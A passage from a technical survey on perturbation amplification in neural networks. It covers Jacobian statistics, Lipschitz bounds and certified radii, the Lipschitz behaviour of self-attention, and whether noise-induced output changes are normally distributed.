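The root-mean-square amplification is 1 in every row, but in the last row, networks built by the same recipe can differ by a factor of 80 in how much they amplify the same perturbation.

The theorem applies to networks with random weights, each of which contributes one value. It doesn't predict the shape of the histogram produced by adding noise many times to one input of one network. If that network is nearly linear around the input, normal noise produces nearly normal output changes, and the network's Jacobian sets their standard deviation. This standard deviation varies widely across random networks.

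Li and colleagues found the same behaviour in residual networks. The output is approximately a log-normal number times a vector of independent normal numbers, and the derivative of the output with respect to the input behaves the same way. When the old signal and the new computation are equally strong, their formula would lower the 5 in Hanin and Nica's variance to 2.25 if the layers fluctuated independently. But residual connections carry activity forward, so the same units tend to stay active and the fluctuations reinforce each other. Including this effect raises the figure to about 5.4. This part of the result depends on an unproved conjecture, which their simulations support.

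Caesar applied the idea to networks at the edge of chaos. In a tanh network 64 units wide, set exactly on the boundary given by infinite-width theory, the squared distance between two nearby inputs typically shrinks by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, although the theory predicts no change. To keep the typical distance constant, the weight variance must be larger by about $8/N$ when the bias variance is 0.05. Earlier simulations had found this shift in the boundary, but earlier calculations had not. Caesar attributes the discrepancy to the calculations averaging over networks while the simulations followed single ones. A test with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and so remove most of the random fluctuation, supports this explanation because the measured shift was about four times smaller.

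### What measurements on trained networks show

Training adjusts all the layers together on the same data, so their weights are no longer independent random numbers. The network's Jacobian is still a product of layer Jacobians, but we can no longer use the theorems to calculate the size of the factors or to conclude that the amplification is log-normal, so it has to be measured.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how the Jacobian of one trained network varies with the input. The network was fully connected and classified all its MNIST training digits correctly. They moved the input along ellipses in random positions, ellipses through three training digits of different classes, and ellipses through three of the same class. The size of the Jacobian dropped sharply near the training digits and stayed roughly constant along the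 random ellipses. Between training digits, it was larger when the digits belonged to different classes.

Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities rather than the logits, which could exaggerate the drop. Softmax probabilities change little when a network is confident, so a network that is confident about its training digits would look insensitive near them even if its logits were not. But they also counted how often hidden units switched on or off along each path. This count does not depend on softmax, and it also fell near the training digits, so the function does seem to be smoother there.

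They also compared thousands of networks with nearly perfect training accuracy, and those with smaller Jacobians tended to lose less accuracy on unseen images. Hoffman and colleagues' two digit classifiers had almost equal accuracy despite very different Jacobians, but those were Jacobians of the logits. Novak and colleagues found that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the softmax Jacobian.

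In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) measured the effect of depth in convolutional networks of 2 to 64 layers. He used five gradient steps to find perturbations that changed the output as much as possible. His susceptibility ratio is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change. The table shows his results for networks with 32 channels (sets of features) per layer.

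| Layers | Untrained, random-noise inputs | Trained, photographs of food |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

From 2 to 32 layers, the ratio grew roughly exponentially in the untrained networks, rising 146-fold, but rose only about fivefold in the trained ones. The number of channels had little consistent effect on the ratio in the trained networks. The ratio seems to matter for errors, since networks with higher ratios were less accurate under attack. At one attack size, the correlation between ratio and accuracy was −0.91.

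The much higher values in the last column are harder to interpret because the two sets of networks differed in both their inputs and their training. The ratios also differ from plain L2 amplifications because Kent divided each squared length by the number of coordinates before taking the square root. For a network with 150,528 inputs and 101 outputs, a ratio of 781 would be an L2 amplification of about 20.

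The ratio of 781 is Kent's figure for a trained ResNet with 18 layers, and a trained ResNet with 152 layers had a ratio of 847. Spread evenly over the layers, these ratios correspond to factors of 1.45 per layer in the smaller network and 1.05 in the larger one. Applying the factor of 1.45 to all 152 layers would give a ratio of more than $10^{24}$.

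## The Lipschitz constant as a limit on output change

Measurements of amplification cover only the perturbations that somebody has tried. A Lipschitz constant covers all of them, including the ones that no attacker has found yet. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change, so a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x+\epsilon) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|\epsilon\|$$

for every input $x$ and every perturbation $\epsilon$. Any number larger than $L$ also satisfies the inequality and is an upper bound on the constant.

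The global Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, while a local constant covers only a region, such as all images within distance 1 of a photograph, and is never larger than the global one. Both depend on the norm we use to measure changes, which is L2 here unless stated otherwise.

For a linear function, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, called the matrix's spectral norm or largest singular value. For a deep network, the constant is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere in the region.

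### From a constant to a guarantee

Let $m(x)$ be the margin at input $x$, and let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the margin. A perturbation can lower the margin by at most $K\|\epsilon\|$, so

$$m(x+\epsilon) \ge m(x) - K\,\|\epsilon\|.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $\|\epsilon\| < m(x)/K$, so no perturbation within that radius can change the answer. The argument also works with a local constant, provided that the constant holds for every input within the radius.

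In the toy network, the margin is 0.4 and its gradient is (2, −4, 3), which has length 5.39, so the guaranteed radius is 0.4 / 5.39 = 0.074. For L-infinity changes, the constant is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 and the radius is 0.044. This is why steps of 0.04 could not change the answer but steps of 0.05 could.

Published constants usually apply to the whole list of logits rather than to the margin. If the list moves by a distance $r$, the difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, which happens when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. The guaranteed radius is then $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula, along with versions for other measures of distance. The toy network has $L = 3.92$, so this radius is 0.072, slightly smaller than the exact radius.

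A Lipschitz constant means little without the margin, because doubling every logit doubles both and leaves the answers and the certified radius unchanged. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about an image, it is guaranteed to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### Why the usual bound is loose

Szegedy and colleagues derived the simplest upper bound in 2013. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so each layer lengthens a change by at most the spectral norm of its weights, and for the whole network

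$$L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_L\|,$$

where the subscript on the last matrix is the number of layers.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports bounds for AlexNet of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. These multiply to about 793,000, before counting the network's normalisation layers. With that bound, a logit margin of 10 guarantees an unchanged prediction only within a radius of 0.000009, which is smaller than a change of one brightness level in one pixel. The paper notes that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds would rule them out.

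The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's actual Lipschitz constant because different layers may stretch different directions. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10, the bound is 100, but the two layers together stretch every change by exactly 10. The bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

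In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) calculated how much too large misalignment between layers could make the product bound. They considered wide layers that each have one dominant direction, unrelated to the others. Even if the ReLUs between two layers switch on and off in the pattern that preserves the most stretching, only a fraction $1/\pi$ of it is passed on. Five layers have four such junctions, so the product bound is about $\pi^4 \approx 100$ times too large. Trained layers have several strong directions that are not independent, so this factor is the most that misalignment alone could explain in such networks.

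The bound can also be loose because it allows for combinations of active ReLUs that no input can produce. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Written as a two-layer network, it has two weight matrices, each with spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2. The slope would be 2 only if both units were active at once, but the first is active only when $x > 0$ and the second only when $x < 0$.

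### Why the exact value is hard to compute

Calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly requires finding the combination of active units that gives the steepest function, among the combinations that some input produces. A network with 20 hidden units has about a million possible combinations, and one with 300 has more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

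The paper also proposes SeqLip, a method that gives a tighter upper bound. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it finds the worst on-off pattern for the units between them, which accounts for some of the misalignment. The paper tests SeqLip on small networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search over the input space comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
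|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

In the ten-layer network, SeqLip removes most of the product bound's overestimate but is still 144 times too high. For an AlexNet with different weights from the one Szegedy and colleagues used, the product bound was 36 million and an approximate version of SeqLip gave 5.5 million.

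Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, takes more of the network into account at once. If the input to a ReLU changes by $a$, its output changes by some $b$ between 0 and $a$, so $b(b-a) \le 0$. The program adds up these inequalities for all the units, each multiplied by a weight, and searches for the weights that prove the smallest $L$. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes this as a leading efficient approach, in contrast to exact methods, whose running time grows exponentially. To handle deeper networks, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses ready-made formulas that satisfy the required matrix inequality.

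Another approach bounds only the local Lipschitz constant. Near a given photograph, many ReLUs cannot switch, so each of them has a fixed slope of 0 or 1. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) tracks the units that stay at zero. For AlexNet and VGG-16, a larger image classifier, this gave the largest guaranteed radii known at the time.

### How far apart the bounds are in practice

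Lower bounds are easier to get, because the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any single input is one. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the largest such norm over a set of training images with the product bound. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. It was already about $10^{27}$ before training.

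Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the true Lipschitz constant. For a classifier with two inputs, they sampled a million points across the whole input space. The steepest point had a Jacobian norm of 144.2, compared with a lower bound of 135.8 from the training data and an upper bound of 389.1. For an 18-layer ResNet, they blended the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms to look for steeper inputs. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.

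This is good evidence about inputs that resemble the data but weaker evidence about the global constant, because a search through blends of photographs leaves almost all of the 150,528-dimensional input space unexplored. Khromov and Singh also tried adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images, which raised the lower bound only marginally.

Both bounds grow during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on a small artificial version of MNIST. With hidden layers of 256 units, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With hidden layers of 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Part of the growth could come from larger logits, since the usual training loss keeps falling as logits grow, even after the answers are right. But the bounds also grew under a squared-error loss, which sets fixed targets for the outputs.

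In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both bounds rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training data. Beyond that point, the bounds fell, as did the error on unseen images. A wider network can fit the data with a smoother function than a network that can barely fit it, whose output has to change more sharply.

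### Self-attention has no global constant

Khromov and Singh could not give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a vision transformer. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain self-attention layers. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

A self-attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, that represent pieces of text or patches of an image. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them, and the weights depend on the tokens too. In the simplest case each token is a single number, and the output for token $i$ is

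$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a learned number. If $x_i = 0$, all the exponents are zero and token $i$ gives equal weight to all $N$ tokens. Differentiating at that point gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the slope. With tokens 0, 100 and −100 and $a = 1$, the first output is 0 and its slope is 6,667. Raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves most of the weight to the token at 100, and the output increases to 57.5. With tokens 0, 1 and −1, the slope is only 1.

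The proof depends on arbitrarily large tokens. Standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, and real transformers keep them bounded by normalising each token first, as *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out. The paper proves that the constant then grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For very long sequences, it gives another bound that does not depend on $n$ but grows faster than exponentially with the size of the tokens.

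Castin and colleagues measured the local constant of attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2. It grew with input length $n$, roughly as $n^{1/4}$ on real text and as $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs built to be difficult. Making the input 16 times longer would thus double the constant for real text and quadruple it for the difficult inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) bounds the local constant using the attention weights at the given input. Across 5,000 photographs, this bound was tighter than earlier ones for every attention layer of a large vision transformer.

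Even if the attention layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, the whole transformer may not. When a token is close to zero, dividing it by its own length greatly amplifies small changes, unless the formula adds a small constant to the denominator. Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention layer so that the weights depend on the squared distance between tokens and two of the learned matrices must be equal. This layer has a finite constant for inputs of any size, with a bound that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}\log n$.

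### Networks trained with Lipschitz limits

Because it is hard to find a good bound for a trained network, many researchers design networks with a limited Lipschitz constant from the start. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Orthogonal weight matrices are especially useful because they preserve the length of every vector. They stretch no direction more than another, so misalignment between the most-stretched directions of successive layers can't loosen the product bound at these layers. Training must still produce large margins, because a small constant guarantees very little when margins are tiny.

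Most such networks have had at most 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. These classifiers use neither attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to bound, nor convolutions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the length of every input vector only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. The classifiers therefore use shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions.

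These networks are usually scored by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a chosen size. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues improved on earlier Lipschitz-limited networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1. That radius is still small, because a change of that size spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by only about two thirds of a brightness level. The perturbations that first fooled AlexNet would have an average L2 size of about 2.5 in an image with the same dimensions.

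The Lipschitz constant of a transformer has proved harder to limit. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed the normalisation layers, scaled down the attention scores and capped the norms of the weights after every training step. They also replaced the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average, which in a network of $N$ layers gives weight $(N-1)/N$ to the layer's input and $1/N$ to its output. A plain sum can double the bound even if the layer's own constant is 1, so 50 layers can multiply it by about $10^{15}$.

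The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Strict limit | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Loose limit | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Looser limit | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The strict limit reduced accuracy by almost half. The last model matched the ordinary transformer but needed four times as much training text. Its bound of $10^{264}$ is also too large to provide a useful guarantee.

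The true constants are probably far smaller than the bounds. In the last model, no activation exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the model operates far from the worst case. That evidence is indirect, since small activations can still change quickly. But if the bounds are this loose, the looseness causes part of the lost accuracy, because training has to make the network much flatter than a constant of 10 would require to bring the bound down to 10.

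Smaller models did better. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also trained two simple CIFAR-10 classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. As adversarial attacks got stronger, the accuracy of the classifier with the smaller bound fell more slowly.

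### Whether robustness requires a small constant

A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust. The constant may be large only because the output changes quickly far from any real input or in directions that increase the margin, neither of which makes the network less robust.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an extreme case in which an invisible change to the input can move the network's internal features any distance, but only along a random direction or within a random subspace that the attacker cannot choose. If the classifier must always give an answer, then for at least one class, an attack along a random direction succeeds with probability close to one half or more on nearly every example, however well separated the classes are.

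The result changes if the classifier can answer "don't know". Balcan and colleagues' classifier finds the nearest training example and gives that example's label only if the example lies within a set distance. To cause an error, the attacker must land close to an example from another class, and a random line in a high-dimensional space almost never passes close to a given point. If that point is twice the set distance away and there are 101 dimensions, the chance is less than one in $10^{30}$. If the classes are well separated, the classifier can therefore be robust even though its features have no Lipschitz constant.

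This proves that a small constant is not necessary in principle, but the proof depends mostly on the attack direction being random. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction always wins, and attacks on real networks follow the gradient, so their directions are far from random. Adversarially trained networks are more relevant in practice. Brau and colleagues note that such a network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove that it is, while a linear classifier has an exact guarantee at every input but may have tiny margins.

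A Lipschitz limit gives a guarantee that anyone can check. Tests of an adversarially trained network cover only the attacks the testers ran, and stronger attacks have broken many defences that had looked successful. A Lipschitz certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Once the bound is known, computing the certified radius for a new input takes a single run of the network, whereas a complete check of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete. The same constant limits the tail of the output changes under normal noise, whether or not those changes are normally distributed.

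## When theory predicts a normally distributed output change

Whether output changes are normally distributed depends first on what varies between draws. There are three possibilities, and each leads to a different normality hypothesis.

| Version | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Single-input | The network and the input | The noise |
| Across-inputs | The network | The input, usually with the noise |
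| Random-weights | The input | The network's weights |

The random-weights version has the strongest theorems behind it, so it is tempting to borrow them for the other two. A tiny network shows why that fails. It has one input $x$ and two hidden units, which compute $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, and its output is

$$f(x) = A\cos x + B\sin x,$$

where the weights $A$ and $B$ are independent standard normal numbers. At any fixed $x$ the output has variance $\cos^2 x + \sin^2 x = 1$, so across random networks it is exactly normal. Now draw $A$ and $B$ once, keep them, and vary $x$ instead. The output is a wave of fixed height. If the noise in $x$ covers many cycles, the histogram has peaks at the two extremes and its lowest point in the middle, which is about as far from a bell curve as a symmetric histogram can get. With very little noise the wave is nearly straight over the range that matters, and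 at most inputs the histogram is close to normal again.

### Noise around one input

For a linear output and normal noise, the single-input version is exactly true. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output, and add independent normal noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $s$ to each of the $n$ inputs. The output changes by

$$g_1\epsilon_1 + g_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + g_n\epsilon_n.$$

Each term is normal with variance $s^2g_i^2$. The sum is normal too, and the variances add, so the change has mean zero and standard deviation

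$$\sqrt{s^2g_1^2 + \dots + s^2g_n^2} = s\,\|g\|_2.$$

In the toy network, the gradient of the margin has length 5.39, so normally distributed noise with $s = 0.05$ gives the margin a standard deviation of 0.27. The starting margin of 0.4 is 1.49 standard deviations above zero, and the answer changes with probability 0.069. Coin flips of ±0.05 give the margin the same standard deviation but change the answer with probability 0.125. So even in a linear network, the standard deviation determines the failure probability only if the change in the margin is normally distributed.

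When a classifier has more than two classes, noise can push two rival classes past the original one at once, so adding up their separate probabilities counts some failures twice. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) makes this point and gives a formula for linear classifiers that uses the joint normal distribution of all the logit differences. The margin is the smallest of these differences, and the smallest of several normal variables is not itself normal. If two rivals are equally close and their differences vary independently, the margin falls on average by 0.56 of one difference's standard deviation, and its distribution is skewed slightly towards low values. The effect disappears if one rival is much closer than the rest. In the toy network, bird starts almost eight standard deviations behind cat, so the margin is effectively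 the difference between cat and dog.

When the input noise is uniform, so that every value between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ is equally likely, a linear output that depends on one input has a rectangular distribution. With two equally weighted inputs the distribution is triangular, and with more inputs it becomes bell-shaped. In *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, Diamzon and Venturi (2025) write the general distribution as a convolution of rectangles, one per input, and the output's standard deviation is $\beta\|g\|_2/\sqrt{3}$.

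The central limit theorem explains the histogram's rounded shape. Han and colleagues use Lyapunov's form of the theorem, which allows the terms to have different sizes as long as they are independent and no small group of them dominates the sum. The second condition can fail even in a very large network. If nearly all of the gradient is on one pixel, the histogram stays nearly rectangular no matter how many other pixels there are. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* also warns that the theorem does not apply for every choice of weights.

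The theorem's normal approximation is also much more accurate near the centre of the distribution than in the tail. With twelve equally weighted inputs and uniform noise, the chance that the output lands more than two standard deviations above the mean is 0.0223, against 0.0228 for a normal curve. At five standard deviations, the chance is about 2 in a billion, while the normal curve gives 3 in 10 million, which is 137 times too high. The output cannot land more than six standard deviations from the mean. But with 150,528 equally weighted inputs, the two probabilities at five standard deviations agree to within 0.1%.

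The independence of the noise terms matters as much as their number. If the same random brightness shift is added to every pixel, the sum contains only one random variable, so a uniformly distributed shift produces a uniformly distributed output change however many pixels there are. Correlated noise still gives a normal linearised output change if the noise is jointly normal. For example, the linearised outputs in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) are exactly normal, with covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ is the Jacobian and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise.

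### What curvature does

A deep network is only approximately linear near an input. The next term in the approximation involves the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast the gradient changes:

$$f(x+\epsilon) - f(x) \approx g\cdot\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon.$$

Suppose all the curvature lies along the gradient, and the output change is $Z + 0.1Z^2$ for a standard normal $Z$. The slope then rises by a fifth of its starting value for each standard deviation of noise. This seemingly mild curvature gives the output change about a 9 in 100,000 chance of landing more than five standard deviations above its mean, roughly 300 times the chance under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

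Curvature distorts the normal distribution much less when it is spread over many directions. Chatterjee (2007), in *Fluctuations of eigenvalues and second order Poincaré inequalities*, considers quadratic outputs with no linear part. In suitable coordinates, such an output is a sum of squared normal variables, each multiplied by an eigenvalue of the matrix that defines the quadratic. These eigenvalues measure the curvature along perpendicular directions. The output is approximately normal exactly when the largest squared eigenvalue is small compared with the sum of all the squared eigenvalues. The distribution is therefore very lopsided with one curved direction and close to normal with ten thousand equally curved ones.

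When the curvature is the same in every direction, the quadratic term is proportional to the squared length of the noise, which barely varies in high dimensions. For the 150,528-dimensional photograph, the standard deviation of the squared length is 0.4% of its mean. Han and colleagues observe that such a function behaves like a linear one, because the curvature adds nearly the same amount on every draw.

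Chatterjee's main theorem extends the idea to any function with two continuous derivatives. For independent normal noise of standard deviation $s$, no event's probability can differ from its value under the matching normal curve by more than

$$\frac{2\sqrt{5}\;s^3\,\kappa_1\,\kappa_2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ is a typical length of the gradient, $\kappa_2$ is a typical size of the strongest curvature, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output. If the function is nearly linear, $\sigma$ is about $s\kappa_1$, and the bound simplifies to $4.5\,s\kappa_2/\kappa_1$. The output is therefore close to normal if the slope changes by only a small fraction over one standard deviation of noise, and less noise brings it closer to normal. A version of the bound with an extra term covers uniform noise. Chatterjee calls the cause of the normality "quite mysterious", since small curvature does not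 seem to give the function any special structure.

The inequality is of little use for rare failures because it limits the absolute error. A bound of 0.001 is excellent near the centre of the distribution, but an event with a predicted chance of one in a billion could still have a true chance of one in a thousand. The inequality guarantees an error below one in a billion only if the slope changes by no more than about 2 parts in 10 billion. The bound is also loose. It is 0.93 for $Z + 0.1Z^2$, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

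### What kinks do

Chatterjee's theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their slope jumps when a unit switches on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is exactly linear, so normally distributed input noise would produce an exactly normal output change. But normal noise has no upper limit, so some draws can switch units, and the draws that cause rare failures often do.

Suppose that an output rises by one unit for each standard deviation of noise in some direction, and that a hidden unit switches on at three standard deviations and doubles the slope. Only about 0.13% of draws pass that threshold, or one or two in a sample of a thousand, so a test on that sample could not reliably distinguish the output changes from a normal distribution. But noise above four standard deviations is now enough to change the output by more than 5, which raises the probability of such a change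 from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 100,000. If the hidden unit had halved the slope instead, the normal distribution would have overestimated this probability.

Diamzon and Venturi tested the linear approximation on trained networks with 31 inputs, 64 units per layer and up to 20 layers. The networks approximated a mathematical operator rather than classifying inputs, and used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. At a noise amplitude of 0.1, the predicted histograms matched simulations with 100,000 draws. At amplitudes of 1 and above, the distributions of some outputs became asymmetric and had heavier tails, though their variances and correlations stayed close to the predictions. Depth made little difference, which Diamzon and Venturi attribute to errors from different units cancelling as they pass through the network.

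Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Estimates of the failure probability based on a linear approximation were most accurate for small noise, and they stayed accurate at larger noise levels in networks trained to have small gradients. But they compared these estimates with results from only 10,000 random draws per image, too few to test a predicted failure probability of one in a million.

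The problem arises repeatedly in networks that take their own output as the next input. Adams and Venturi used such networks to predict physical systems step by step, and found that carrying a single normal distribution forward eventually became unstable. To fix this, they tracked many sample points, each with its own local approximation.

### Exact means and variances

For small networks it is possible to calculate the output's mean and variance exactly, kinks included. If a unit receives a normal input $W$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output after the ReLU is

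$$\mathbb{E}[\max(W,0)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. The mean output of a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such terms. The variance also needs the average product of every pair of units, since units that share inputs vary together.

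*Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input* (Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem) derives the exact mean for any normal input, but the exact variance only when the input has zero mean and the hidden units have no biases. It extends the formulas to deeper networks by linearising everything before and after one chosen ReLU layer. On LeNet, a small digit classifier, the extended formula overestimated the variances of the ten logits by factors of 1.6 to 2.7. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) removes both restrictions for networks with one hidden layer. In a test on a network that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries, the gap between formula and simulation shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, as expected if all the error comes from the simulation.

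A second hidden layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, replace each layer's output with a normal distribution that has the mean and covariance given by the formulas, then repeat this for the next layer. They also built a network on which this method fails. Its first unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and its second fires only if it receives more than 3, so it never fires. The method replaces the first unit's output with a normal variable of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so it wrongly predicts that the second unit sometimes fires.

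For smooth activations and small noise, Kuang and Lin prove that the error of their method shrinks with the fourth power of the noise size, compared with the second power for ordinary linearisation. They measure error by comparing averages of smooth functions of the output. A failure probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1, so the guarantee does not cover it. The method also does not handle softmax or attention.

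*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that tracks higher cumulants from layer to layer, in addition to the mean and covariance. Higher cumulants are numbers that describe features of a distribution such as lopsidedness and heavy tails. The method's guarantee holds on average over random weights as the width grows, so any particular trained network could be an exception.

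Knowing the exact mean and variance of a distribution does not show that it is normal. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is centred on zero outputs exactly zero half the time and is never negative, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has 25% of its probability below zero.

### A limit on the tail without normality

Let $f$ have global Lipschitz constant $K$, and let $\epsilon$ be independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate. The Gaussian concentration inequality, a standard result in probability theory, is

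$$P\big(f(x+\epsilon) - \mathbb{E}f(x+\epsilon) \ge t\big) \le e^{-t^2/(2K^2s^2)}.$$

The same bound applies to falls below the mean. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so distributions that aren't normal can satisfy it too. People sometimes read it as support for the normality hypothesis because its right-hand side has the exponential factor of a normal curve with standard deviation $Ks$. But a constant function satisfies it, and so does the absolute value $|Z|$ of a standard normal number, with $K = 1$, even though $|Z|$ is never negative and its histogram is half of a bell curve.

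The number of inputs does not appear in the inequality, which also needs no assumption about curvature or kinks. The inequality is reasonably tight for a linear function. At $t = 5Ks$, the upper bound is 3.7 in a million, about 13 times the true probability of 0.29 in a million.

The inequality can be loose because $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere, while the tail of a nearly linear output depends on the gradient at the image. If $K$ is ten times the length of that gradient, a change of five actual standard deviations is only half of $Ks$, and the upper limit on its probability is 0.88. With the product bounds on $K$ for real classifiers, the limit is indistinguishable from 1. A local constant gives a better limit if one adds the probability that the noise leaves the region where the constant holds. Standard self-attention has no finite global constant, so the inequality does not apply to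 it unless the size of its tokens is limited.

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which Chatterjee takes as his starting point, bounds the variance of the output by $s^2$ times the average squared length of the gradient over the noise. One steep region far from the image hardly affects that average, but it can raise $K$ enormously. However, the variance alone gives only weak limits on the probability of rare events.

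### Normal logits give skewed probabilities

Whether the change is normal also depends on which output is measured. With two classes, softmax gives the rival class the probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the rival's logit minus the original class's. Suppose that under noise $d$ is exactly normal with mean −4 and standard deviation 1.

| Logit difference | Position | Rival's probability |
|---|---|---|
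| −6 | Two standard deviations down | 0.0025 |
| −4 | Centre | 0.018 |
| −2 | Two standard deviations up | 0.119 |

Increasing the logit difference by one step raises the probability by 0.101, while decreasing it by the same amount lowers the probability by only 0.016. The histogram of probabilities is concentrated near zero and has a long right tail.

A normal curve fitted directly to these probabilities fits very poorly. Their mean is 0.028 and their standard deviation is 0.032, so the curve gives a 19% chance of a negative probability. The answer changes when the rival's probability passes 0.5, which is almost 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the curve puts the chance of that at less than one in $10^{49}$. The same change occurs when the logit difference passes zero, which is four standard deviations above its mean, and the true chance is 3 in 100,000.

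RoMA's runner-up score is a probability of this kind, so its rescaling step matters. In the two-class example, the right rescaling converts the probabilities back into logit differences. With more classes, the runner-up score is the highest of several probabilities, and no single rescaling is guaranteed to make it normally distributed.

### Pooling many inputs

In the across-inputs version, normality can fail even if every single photograph behaves perfectly. Let $G$ be the length of the gradient at a randomly chosen photograph. Given the photograph, the output change is normal with standard deviation $sG$, so a change from the pool has the form

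$$\Delta = s\,G\,Z,$$

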